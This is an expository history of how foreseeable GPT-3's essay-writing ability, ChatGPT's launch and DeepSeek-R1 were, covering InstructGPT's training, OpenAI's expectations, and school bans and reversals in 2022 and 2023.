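The summary does not give a starting date for the six to nine months. They ended between late November 2020 and late February 2021 if counted from the paper, or between April and July 2021 if counted from the meeting. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a larger model called Gopher in November and December 2020 but did not announce it until a year later. A group led by Huawei published a Chinese-language model of about GPT-3's size in April 2021. In August 2021, more than fourteen months after the GPT-3 paper, AI21 Labs offered an English-language model of similar size to anyone who signed up.

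Downloadable weights took longer to appear. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) cites several of GPT-3's successors, including two large Chinese models, Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, and GPT-J-6B, which a volunteer group released in June 2021. Anyone could download GPT-J-6B, but it had about 1/29 as many parameters as GPT-3. Meta shared OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size, with approved researchers in May 2022, and the general public could download one that July, when BLOOM was released.

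The participants' estimate was therefore about right for when a rich laboratory could build such a model, but much too short for when the public could use one. Gopher also shows that outsiders cannot always tell when a laboratory has replicated a model. August 2021 was the important date for schools because students could then use an English model of GPT-3's size without OpenAI's permission, three months before OpenAI dropped its waiting list.

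Tamkin and colleagues also recorded that language models were likely to affect education by changing how people write essays and evaluate text. One participant noted that giving API access to groups from different parts of society could provide an early signal of such changes. OpenAI could have given some schools or examination boards access on that basis, but its published priorities for academic access did not include education.

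### What teachers tried and reported

Some teachers had started responding to language models before GPT-3 existed. Otsuki (2020), in *OK, computer*, described fine-tuning GPT-2 for half an hour on 188 student papers from an anthropology course. The resulting four-paragraph essay seemed to use examples from the assigned book but lost its thread in places. Otsuki would have failed it, though light revision could have brought it up to a C. In January 2020, Otsuki predicted that programs would write C-grade essays within a few years. Otsuki thought a ban would not work and wanted students to learn to write with the software.

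In May 2020, a week before the GPT-3 paper, the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin published a similar warning, Bailey's *How teachers can prepare for AI-based writing*. Bailey told teachers to prepare now and suggested assigning specific or personal topics and having students write part of an assignment in class. He also recommended Turnitin's own software. He expected machine writing to arrive gradually, through increasingly capable grammar checkers, and said it would not arrive as a button that produces a finished paper.

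GPT-3 received its first marks for coursework in February 2021. EduRef, a commercial education website, asked a panel of professors to set assignments in four subjects. It gave the assignments to GPT-3 and to students and recent graduates, and the panel marked the work with the names removed. The Next Web's *Who writes better essays* (2021) reported the grades.

| Assignment | GPT-3 | Human writers |
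|---|---|---|
| American history | B− | B and C+ |
| Law (policy memo) | B− | One of three did better |
| Research methods | C | B and D |
| Creative writing | Fail | A to D+ |

GPT-3 took between 3 and 20 minutes per assignment, while the human writers took three days on average. The test used only one machine essay per subject, which is too few to show how GPT-3 would usually do. The project manager, Sam Larson, also helped GPT-3 by generating two papers for each of the three academic subjects and submitting the more essay-like one, after light edits for length and repetition. The other paper usually just restated the question. A student would also have chosen and edited a draft, so the grades are a fair guide to what a student could hand in, provided the student could recognise the better draft.

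In March 2021, John Warner, a writing teacher and author of *Why They Can't Write*, warned about the challenge GPT-3 posed to teaching. In a column for Inside Higher Ed just after ChatGPT appeared, Warner recalled that warning and was less alarmed than most colleagues because of it, but still found the improvement since then remarkable. Warner had learned from following GPT-3 closely what kind of problem was coming, but much less about how soon the writing would be good.

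In May 2022, the education blog Curmudgucation (2022) discussed another of Warner's articles on GPT-3 and tried a commercial writing tool called Jarvis. When asked to compare its own grammar with Joan Didion's, the tool invented a writer named James Jarvis and described him as someone who "meticulously follows" grammar as if it were sheet music. The blog concluded that people were perhaps overselling GPT-3.

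The same month, Mike Sharples, an emeritus professor of educational technology at the Open University, published the best-known experiment of the period (Sharples, 2022). He typed "The construct of 'learning styles' is problematic because" into the Playground, and GPT-3 continued with a short essay in good English, with headings and an account of a study by Dunn and Dunn. When he added the word "References", GPT-3 generated a citation for the study. Dunn and Dunn are real researchers, but neither the study nor the journal issue cited existed. Sharples then asked GPT-3 to assess the essay, and its assessment praised the use of evidence without mentioning that the study was invented.

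In *Automated Essay Writing*, a longer version for a journal, Sharples (2022) reported that two plagiarism checkers rated the essay more than 95 per cent original. He expected teachers to "ignore, resist, then belatedly accommodate" the new tools, as they had with pocket calculators and mobile phones. Teachers were still at the first stage according to Sharples and Pérez y Pérez (2022), who wrote in July in *Original essays written in seconds* that such models had been around since 2019 "making scarcely a dent on university education". Both had a book on computer storytelling to promote, and they were giving an impression, not survey results, but it fits how surprised universities were a few months later.

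Other reports from 2022 described about the same quality of work as EduRef had found. Inframethodology's *The Automatic C*, a July post by a specialist in academic writing, reported that GPT-3 was getting mainly Cs even with the specialist's guidance. The Decoder reported a Reddit user's account of completing coursework with GPT-3 and cited the EduRef test as support, but that test's four essays are weak evidence for the account.

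A much better result came just too late to serve as a warning, because it depended on davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI released in late November 2022, within days of ChatGPT. In *The Death of the Short-Form Physics Essay in the Coming AI Revolution*, Yeadon, Inyang and colleagues (2022) used davinci-003 to generate ten sets of five 300-word answers for a physics module at Durham University, and five markers graded the unedited text. The average was 71 per cent, the same as the module's usual average and enough for a first-class mark.

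### Ignored, or out of reach

Few schools and universities acted on the public evidence. They may have ignored it, or most teachers may have been unable to use it because they had no access to the model, lacked the skill to get good work out of it, or tried it and saw poor results.

Lack of access explains much of educators' inaction before November 2021. Teachers could read about GPT-3 but could not give it next week's homework question, which would have been the most persuasive test. Crawford (2022), in *AI writing has entered a new dimension*, wrote that people who had only heard of GPT-3 wondered what the big deal was, while those who had tried it no longer wondered. Hua and Raley (2023), in *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code*, likewise argue that models became more mysterious to the public because they were put behind APIs and built too large for ordinary users to run.

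After the waiting list ended, access and cost no longer explain much of why so few educators acted. OpenAI charged 6 US cents for about 750 words from its strongest model, so one attempt at a 3,000-word essay cost about 24 cents. Essay mills, businesses that write students' assignments for them, charged up to £400 for 20 pages. Sharples found it easy to sign up and needed only one attempt to generate the learning-styles essay.

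Getting a good essay from GPT-3 still took skill. Below Sharples's article, a reader who had used the same opening words reported getting something a 14-year-old might have written, and later only a single paragraph. Sharples explained that the newest version of GPT-3 needed an instruction, such as a request for a student essay, while the experiment had used an older version that continued the text it was given. An ordinary teacher had no reason to know that the two versions needed different prompts.

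Krause, in *AI Can Save Writing by Killing "The College Essay"*, reported similar trouble from a university writing class that spent about a month with GPT-3 in late 2022. Neither Krause nor the students could get more than about two useful paragraphs from a single prompt, so they had to combine the output of several. Some students found the model useful for ideas, while others found using it more work than writing the essay themselves. Krause also pointed out that anyone who wanted to cheat on a badly designed assignment could more easily find a finished paper through Google.

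A teacher who tested GPT-3 in early 2022 and decided to change nothing that term had some reason to. The essays were mediocre, cited sources that did not exist and took patience to produce. But it would have been a mistake to assume they would stay that way. GPT-2's essay had failed in 2020, GPT-3 was getting Cs and the occasional B− a year later, and the original GPT-3 paper showed abilities rising with size across eight models. Even people who expected further improvement were unsure of the timing. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, Rosenzweig wrote in Times Higher Education (*If machines do the writing, students will stop doing the thinking*) that it would not be long before students could produce convincing papers in minutes.

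Institutions have a weaker excuse than individual teachers. A university or an examination board needed only a few people to repeat EduRef's test on its own assignments, without every teacher having to master prompting. EduRef, a small commercial website, had run the test while GPT-3 still had a waiting list. Many universities also had computer science staff who followed these models closely. After ChatGPT's release, another contributor to Inside Higher Ed wrote of the reaction on campuses that "we knew something like this was coming".

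The amount of notice depends on which event a teacher could have used.

| Date | Event | Days before ChatGPT (30 November 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2020 | The GPT-3 paper names essay fraud as a misuse | 916 |
| 11 June 2020 | The API opens to chosen applicants | 902 |
| 18 February 2021 | The Next Web reports professors' marks for GPT-3 | 650 |
| 18 November 2021 | Sign-up opens without a waiting list | 377 |
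| 17 May 2022 | Sharples publishes the learning-styles essay | 197 |

The first two intervals, of about two and a half years, overstate how much notice teachers had. The paper mentioned essays in three or four words and the API was closed to nearly everyone, so teachers could plan little from either. The marks from February 2021 are a better starting point, because teachers could see the task, the grade and the time it took. The marks came 21 months before ChatGPT, but only nine months before any student in a supported country could sign up for GPT-3. A school had until November 2021 to prepare for its cleverest and most determined students, and another 377 days, until ChatGPT's release, to prepare for the rest.

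Those 377 days covered a whole round of course planning. A university department could have used them to add a supervised component or a short oral discussion to its essays for the autumn of 2022. An examination board with two-year courses probably could not have replaced its coursework in that time. The department's changes would still have been useful if GPT-3 had never improved, because they also make it harder to hand in work bought from an essay mill. In a review of earlier surveys that Sharples cites, 15.7 per cent of students admitted paying someone else to write an assignment.

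## ChatGPT in 2022: surprise or foreseeable progress

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free public website that answered typed questions in ordinary language. More than a million people used it within five days. It surprised many of them, who had never tried a language model. Many researchers found it familiar because OpenAI had been selling closely related models through its API since January and had published most of the method.

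### Teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers, mostly for requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's Playground. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations, trained a reward model on the rankings, and then used the reward model to train the fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning.

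The contractors began by writing good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict those answers token by token. The contractors then ranked four to nine model-generated answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons.

OpenAI used the rankings to train the reward model, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. For each pair of answers, the training penalty is

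−log σ(r_w − r_l),

where r_w is the score of the answer the contractor preferred, r_l is the score of the other one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference into a probability. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the reward model is predicting with 88 per cent probability that a person would choose it, and the penalty is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the probability is 12 per cent and the penalty is 2.13. Training reduces the average penalty, so the scores come to match what the contractors liked.

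In the reinforcement learning, the language model answered prompts from a further set of 31,000, and the reward model scored each answer. An algorithm then adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody rated answers at this stage, so the language model could have drifted towards odd text that happened to score well. To limit this, OpenAI subtracted an amount from the score that grew as the model moved away from the version trained on demonstrations:

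β log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)).

Here π_RL(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the version trained on demonstrations, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. OpenAI also mixed in some of GPT-3's original next-token training, because without it the model got worse at reading comprehension and translating French.

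Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. That fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3 was given a prompt containing examples to help it follow instructions. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best such prompt, so part of InstructGPT's advantage was that users didn't have to write one. The remaining gap suggests that fine-tuning did more than replace a good general-purpose prompt, though a prompt written for each request might have narrowed it.

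The test prompts came from people already using early versions of InstructGPT, which could have favoured it, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results were similar. Raters who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT.

The raters preferred the small model to the large one, but this does not mean it knew as much. On a test of truthfulness, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size, although the larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3 models of their size. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, such as summarising, InstructGPT invented information in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

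OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that training GPT-3 to follow instructions "unlocks" abilities the model already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. This training used less than 2 per cent of the computing power and data of GPT-3's original training, so OpenAI thought it could not have taught the model much that was new. That is plausible but indirect, since it infers how much the model learned from the amount of computing power and data used.

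### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

OpenAI's customers could use several of ChatGPT's relatives before the public saw ChatGPT.

| Date | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | An early InstructGPT, trained only on demonstrations | Customers admitted to the API |
| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT becomes the API's default | Anyone in a supported country with an account |
| March 2022 | text-davinci-002, from the newer GPT-3.5 series | The same |
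| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training | OpenAI's staff and a few outsiders |
| 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-003, the first in the series to use full reinforcement learning | Anyone in a supported country with an account |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Almost anyone, free |

The January release came 307 days before ChatGPT, and the general press covered it. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) quoted Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want. He said that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might start on theories of gravity and relativity because it was predicting what a web page would contain. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

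ChatGPT started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI (2022) used the InstructGPT method with different data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these conversations with the InstructGPT data, rewritten as dialogue. Trainers also chatted with the model and ranked alternative versions of its replies, and OpenAI trained the model on the results over several rounds.

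John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the project, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that the chat format had made the trainers' task clearer. "Complete this text in a helpful way" is a vague instruction, but people already have an idea of how a helpful robot should talk. The trainers' examples were therefore more consistent, and the model learned to behave more sensibly and became better at recognising its limits.

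In its launch post, OpenAI illustrated the difference between InstructGPT and ChatGPT with a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replied that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit. Because OpenAI chose the example, it does not show how often ChatGPT would catch a false premise. OpenAI also warned in the post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense.

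### What OpenAI expected

Early testers gave OpenAI little reason to expect a success. Schulman told Kara Manke, of the University of California, Berkeley, that 30 or 40 friends and relatives had tried the chatbot and liked it, but that "no one really raved about it". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman remembered about 200 testers whom the company had to pay. He and Schulman may have been describing different groups, but both remembered a lukewarm response.

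OpenAI's staff could also compare ChatGPT with a better model, GPT-4, which had finished training in August. Brockman explained that once people at OpenAI have a new model, they see only flaws in the old one. In the autumn, the company put the chatbot aside and tried to build specialist assistants for particular professions, but it lacked the data to train them well and returned to the general chatbot. Brockman told Fortune that he had not known whether it would work (Kahn, 2023, *The inside story of ChatGPT*). *Inside ChatGPT*, from Lenny's Newsletter, reports that the team then prepared the launch in a ten-day sprint.

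Accounts differ over why OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kahn describes the release as almost a last resort after the specialist chatbots had failed. Forbes, which Willison (2025) quotes, also mentions the excitement around the image generator Stable Diffusion that autumn. In 2026 Brockman recalled wanting to test the company's servers under real use before GPT-4 arrived. OpenAI was also raising money at the time, though it told Fortune that the timing was a coincidence. Several of these motives could have applied. The accounts from early 2023 deserve more weight, since Brockman's later account makes a hesitant decision look more planned.

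OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview" and asked users to report its mistakes. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, described ChatGPT on Twitter as an early demo with many limitations, but added that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal, i think". Many OpenAI employees did not notice the launch, including some who worked on safety. Some of those who did notice bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to reporting by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel quoted in Willison (2023). ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

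Four people who had worked on ChatGPT described their reactions a few months later in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an MIT Technology Review article. Leike admitted that OpenAI still did not understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast. Schulman had expected it to be intuitive and to gain a following, but not to become so popular with the public. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, thought that staff who used the models every day forgot how surprising they could be to other people. Liam Fedus had been somewhat more optimistic before the release. The odds seemed poor because so many general chatbots had failed, but the private test had convinced Fedus that people might enjoy this one.

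OpenAI's actions before launch support the stories of how little it expected from ChatGPT, although people may exaggerate their surprise after a success. It left inefficient software running on its public servers even though its researchers had faster versions, and its login system became a bottleneck almost immediately. If OpenAI had expected a million users in a week, it would probably have fixed both problems before launch.

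Low expectations also affected how OpenAI judged the risks. Before release, staff and outside groups tested ChatGPT by trying to make it misbehave. But Agarwal recalled that the team had not considered it a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already public and produced the same kinds of unwanted output. Schulman's standard was that ChatGPT should be more factual and safer than InstructGPT and similar models. Such comparisons can show whether individual answers have become more dangerous, but not what happens when vastly more people use the model. For example, a model that writes slightly better essays than its predecessor causes schools far more trouble if a whole class uses it.

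### What was new about ChatGPT

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told reporters in January 2023 that ChatGPT was "nothing revolutionary" but "well put together". *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'* (Carpenter, 2023) also reports his later clarification that he was criticising the public impression of ChatGPT as a unique breakthrough far ahead of everyone else, not OpenAI's work.

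The history of the techniques supports LeCun. Researchers had used human preferences to train programs for Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, and later to train language models to summarise text. Other companies also had chatbots before ChatGPT came out. Kahn reports that Google had built LaMDA but hesitated to release it because misuse might damage the company's reputation. According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled in 2026 that the company had an early version of Claude by then but held it back. Amodei had worried that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Outsiders could not, however, compare these unreleased models with ChatGPT.

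Meta's own record shows the limits of that argument. In the summer of 2022 it released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that was sometimes incoherent or offensive. That autumn it released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and took the demo down after three days. Carpenter concluded that users care a great deal about how well a product works for them, even when companies have roughly the same technology. LeCun had praised how well OpenAI put its product together, so he could agree with this. But if Carpenter is right, the age of the techniques is a poor guide to whether the public should have been impressed.

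Some of ChatGPT's makers also played down its novelty, but for a different reason. Leike told Heaven that it was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models and that "the same basic models" had been on the API for almost a year. On this view, ChatGPT gave the public access to an ability that already existed. The comparison best fits text-davinci-002, which shared ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 base and had been available for about eight months. The InstructGPT models in Ouyang and colleagues' paper used the older GPT-3.

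Anyone in a supported country could already use the earlier models through the Playground, so the November release changed access mainly by making it cheaper and more convenient. The models had also improved. The Durham physics essays that averaged a first-class mark came from text-davinci-003, released two days before ChatGPT, whereas in July a writing specialist had reported that GPT-3 produced mainly C-grade work. The comparison is rough because the subjects and markers differed, but a teacher who had tested GPT-3 that summer could reasonably have been surprised by the quality of the essays in December.

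Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. "Not exactly," Schulman replied. He said an outside company could have come fairly close if GPT-3.5 had been available for fine-tuning, but only through several rounds in which people corrected the model's answers. Putting a chat window on text-davinci-003 would also have come fairly close. That model wrote well, but was less accurate than ChatGPT about facts and the limits of its knowledge.

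Others argue that being easy to use is itself a capability. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT scored about the same as earlier models on standard benchmarks but was better at working out what people wanted, and that users could correct it by replying. Researchers usually choose benchmark prompts carefully, so the scores reflect what a model can do for someone who knows how to prompt it, whereas a pupil types one careless sentence. Most pupils will not get a decent essay from a model that needs four attempts and a special prompt, so a model that produces one on the first attempt gives them something new.

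InstructGPT provides some evidence for this, since raters preferred a much smaller model once it responded to ordinary requests. Schulman also told Manke that ChatGPT might have just crossed a threshold where it made things up rarely enough to be useful. However, free access and a clear website help people use any model, so it would be odd to count them as abilities of the model itself. Understanding a badly worded request does count as one, because it depends on the model's weights and an outsider can measure it.

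Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, wrote *On overexcitable children* in March 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. In it he mocked people who denied that anything important had happened. He imagined the Wright brothers circling a cornfield while children run out to watch. The parents explain that the aeroplane only "seems to fly", that it has not solved the mystery of how birds do it, and that other inventors built perfectly good machines years ago, or could have done. In the comments Aaronson named his targets as the linguist Noam Chomsky and Chomsky's allies. The story does not mention LeCun.

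Some readers objected to the comparison. One argued that Chomsky could accept that language models were useful and still doubt that they explained human language, just as an aeroplane does not explain how birds fly. Another pointed out that people have used the Wright brothers to defend many bad ideas. Aaronson replied that the aeroplane was now flying. That is a fair answer to someone who still called language models a wild idea in 2023, but it does not help anyone predict which inventions will work.

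Aaronson's post also described a bet by the economist Bryan Caplan, who had given ChatGPT a D on a midterm exam and wagered that no AI would get As on his exams before 2029. Three months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, and Caplan admitted he had been wrong, though he did not yet concede the bet. This case involves only one exam and one grader, but Caplan made the same mistake as a teacher who judged future models by GPT-3's mediocre essays.

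These positions conflict less than their tone suggests, because LeCun was talking about the techniques, Leike about the underlying model, and Schulman about what ordinary users could get from it. LeCun was largely right about the techniques. Ordinary users matter most for schools, and ChatGPT was new to those users.

### What people could have foreseen

A person can be surprised by what a model can do, who can use it, how quickly people adopt it, or what follows. Someone could have expected one of these and been completely wrong about another. Judging each without hindsight means considering only what people could have known before 30 November 2022.

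Anyone who had used OpenAI's API in 2022 could have largely foreseen what ChatGPT could do. They knew that models could write essays, answer questions and follow instructions, and that each version had been better than the last. OpenAI's staff knew much more, since they had already seen GPT-4. People who relied on the news could have learned from Axios that models now followed instructions, but not how good the models were. The improvement in accuracy was harder to foresee, and the version that wrote first-class physics essays became available to outsiders only two days before ChatGPT.

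Outsiders could have predicted that ordinary people would get free access fairly soon, but not when, because OpenAI itself had shelved the project that autumn. Meta had let the public try two models within a few months, Google was known to have another, and people had quickly taken up Stable Diffusion, a free image generator. A cautious observer might have expected Galactica's failure to make companies more careful. A reasonable forecast in mid-November would therefore have been a good free chatbot within a year or two, with a wide margin of error. Rosenzweig made a similar forecast a week before the launch.

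Hardly anyone seems to have foreseen how fast people would adopt ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff knew the model best, and their highest known bet was too low by a factor of ten. Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything". Knowing the model well may have made their forecasts worse, because they were comparing ChatGPT with GPT-4 and the public had nothing to compare it with.

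The test group could not have corrected this error. Schulman thinks ChatGPT spread partly because people shared what they had done with it, which gave others ideas. A few dozen testers working privately could not start that process, so their mild approval gave almost no information about how a million strangers would behave.

In 2026, Brockman described the mistake as a "prediction error" about which model people would want. He had expected GPT-4 to change the world and thought of ChatGPT as preparation for it. This fits Jack Clark's point that experts are poor at judging timing. OpenAI later erred in the opposite direction when it hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but was still just short in July 2026, according to The Information (2026). By then the company had three years of data on its users, so lack of experience does not fully explain its difficulty predicting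 demand in 2022.

Some of what followed was easy to foresee. The GPT-3 paper had warned of essay fraud, and within two months of ChatGPT's launch several large American school districts had blocked it on their networks. OpenAI had predicted other misuse less well. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told Fortune that the company's greatest fear about GPT-3 had been political disinformation, but that the most common malicious use was advertising spam.

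People who did not foresee ChatGPT's adoption also did not foresee the commercial consequences, which depended on it. Google reportedly declared an internal "code red", and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI. Amodei's fear of an arms race is the best evidence that anyone expected this kind of reaction. His account comes from a 2026 interview, in which he was looking back as a competitor, but Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back is consistent with it.

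The evidence available in mid-2022 already gave schools reason to test their assignments, whether or not they foresaw all of this. Adoption had more effect on how urgently they had to act. A department can handle three suspicious essays individually, but it needs a common policy when it may have three hundred.

### DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025

The same distinctions apply to a later public shock. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1-preview in September 2024. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, fell by 17 per cent, and the company lost about $590 billion in market value, a record for one day.

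Specialists had several warnings. In November 2024 DeepSeek let people try a preview of R1 on its website and promised to publish a model's weights later. On 26 December it released V3, including the base model from which it built R1. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, and mentioned that DeepSeek had used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. All of this was public 25 days before the release of R1 and 32 days before Nvidia's shares fell.

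DeepSeek added reinforcement learning to this base, but its rewards came from a different source than ChatGPT's. For a mathematics problem, a program checked whether the final answer was correct, so DeepSeek did not need people to rank the answers. The model attempted each problem several times, and the algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. For example, if 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the four correct attempts more likely and the other twelve less likely.

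DeepSeek first applied this directly to the V3 base model, without demonstrations, and called the result R1-Zero. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To train R1, DeepSeek therefore started with a few thousand readable examples and then alternated between examples and reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same competition, about the same as OpenAI's o1.

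That increase is much larger than any in InstructGPT's benchmark results, which makes it harder to argue that R1's training merely made existing ability easier to reach. Some researchers do argue this. In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported experiments on smaller models from other developers. Reinforcement learning helped a model succeed in its first few attempts, but given a great many attempts, the base models without that training solved as many problems or more. Whichever explanation is correct, a student who hands in one answer still benefits from the training.

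The public dispute was about whether R1 fitted an existing trend. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Amodei disagreed in an essay that month, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that V3 was the more important advance, that it should have attracted attention in December, and that it was roughly in line with the falling cost of training. He estimated that V3 came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older. R1 then added a stage of reinforcement learning that several companies were already exploring.

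Amodei ran a competitor of DeepSeek and used the essay to support American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. His dates are correct, though, and he did consider it new that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost. DeepSeek had also released a competitor to o1 with downloadable weights 130 days after OpenAI announced o1-preview. Downloadable weights at GPT-3's scale had taken more than two years to appear, so anyone who expected replicating o1 to take that long would have been badly wrong.

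Specialists could therefore have foreseen by December what R1 would be able to do, and DeepSeek had announced that it would give people access. Adoption and the market's reaction were much harder to foresee. DeepSeek's free app had topped Apple's American download chart by 27 January, and Nvidia's shares fell after a weekend of intense publicity. Investors had money at stake and could have read the V3 report a month earlier, so lack of information was not their main difficulty. They may not have understood what the report implied about demand for chips, or they may have waited to see whether a cheap base model could produce something as good as o1. Nvidia's shares had passed their earlier level by the end of June, which suggests that the January fall was an overreaction, although later news could also have raised the price.

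## Schools and universities after ChatGPT: bans, detectors and reversals, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a few weeks before the Christmas holiday. Many students were finishing essays and take-home exams that teachers had set weeks or months earlier. Schools and universities made their first decisions about ChatGPT in December and January, when they had little idea how many students were using it.

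### Early surveys of student use

The Stanford Daily's *Scores of Stanford students used ChatGPT on final exams, survey suggests* (2023) reported one of the first polls. The student newspaper ran it from 9 to 15 January on Fizz, an anonymous app for people with a Stanford email address. It counted 4,497 respondents but warned that the number might be inflated. About 17 per cent said they had used ChatGPT for their autumn assignments or exams, most of them only to brainstorm or outline. About 5 per cent had submitted ChatGPT's text with few or no edits, but the article does not make clear whether that means 5 per cent of all respondents (about 225 people) or of those who had used ChatGPT (about 38). The Cheat Sheet's *Student Survey*, an issue of a newsletter about academic cheating, agreed that many students had probably used ChatGPT in their finals but called the poll poor evidence of it.

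Study.com, which sells online courses, got a far higher figure the same month. Of 1,000 students over 18, 89 per cent said they had used ChatGPT for homework, a result so high that Futurism questioned the company's methods. Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. teens who've heard of ChatGPT have used* reported a more careful survey of 1,453 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2023 using a panel recruited mainly by random sampling. A third had never heard of ChatGPT, and 13 per cent had used it for schoolwork. Pew's respondents were younger, but age seems unlikely to explain such a large difference, especially as Pew asked months later.

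None of these surveys measured whether students were cheating more than before. Denise Pope, a Stanford education researcher, had been asking high-school students about cheating for over 15 years. In *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023), Pope reported that 60 to 70 per cent had long admitted to at least one form of cheating in the previous month, and that the figure stayed level or fell slightly in 2023. This is good evidence against a sudden rise in the number of students who cheat, but it doesn't show whether students who already cheated were doing so more often.

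*What Do Teachers Think of ChatGPT?* (Prothero, 2023) reported a nationally representative American survey in which 51 per cent of teachers had used ChatGPT, a higher share than among students. By then, several of the country's largest school districts had blocked it.

### Blocking ChatGPT and unblocking it

Seattle's public schools blocked ChatGPT on school devices in December 2022, then gave access to teachers who wanted to use it in their work. *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat* (O'Brien and Gecker, 2023) reported that Los Angeles and other large districts had also begun blocking it by the new year. New York City, the largest district in the United States, confirmed its block on 3 January 2023, 34 days after ChatGPT's release. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reported that the city cited harm to learning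 and doubts about whether the chatbot's answers were safe and accurate. Schools could request access to study the technology.

The block covered only the city's devices and networks, so pupils could still use ChatGPT at home, where they wrote the essays that teachers were most worried about. It mainly restricted pupils who depended on school computers. Pew later found that 75 per cent of teenagers in households earning $75,000 or more had heard of ChatGPT, compared with 41 per cent in households earning less than $30,000. Blocking the site at school can only have made it harder for poorer pupils to catch up.

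Still, the district needed time, and it could block a website much faster than it could rewrite a curriculum. City & State's *After banning ChatGPT, NYC Schools consider how to use it* (2023) reported in February that officials were reconsidering. On 18 May, 135 days after the city confirmed the block, its schools chancellor, David Banks, announced that the city would encourage teachers and pupils to explore the technology. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, Banks called the initial caution justified but said that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what AI could do for pupils and teachers. He promised examples of good practice, a toolkit for classroom discussions and a place for schools to share what they learned. Klein's *180 Degree Turn* (2023) reported that the city announced an AI policy laboratory in October.

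Banks also wrote that many city teachers had already been teaching about AI through a computer science programme. At one middle school in Queens, pupils were checking ChatGPT's answers for accuracy while teachers tried using AI to plan lessons and grade papers. New York therefore had staff who could have tested GPT-3 on the city's assignments in 2022, but the central office consulted them only after the block.

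The Australian states of New South Wales, Queensland, Victoria, Tasmania and Western Australia blocked ChatGPT in government schools in early 2023. South Australia did not, and by mid-2023 it was testing its own chatbot, with added safeguards, in some secondary schools. In October the country's education ministers agreed on a national framework that allowed schools to use such tools from 2024, about a school year after the blocks began.

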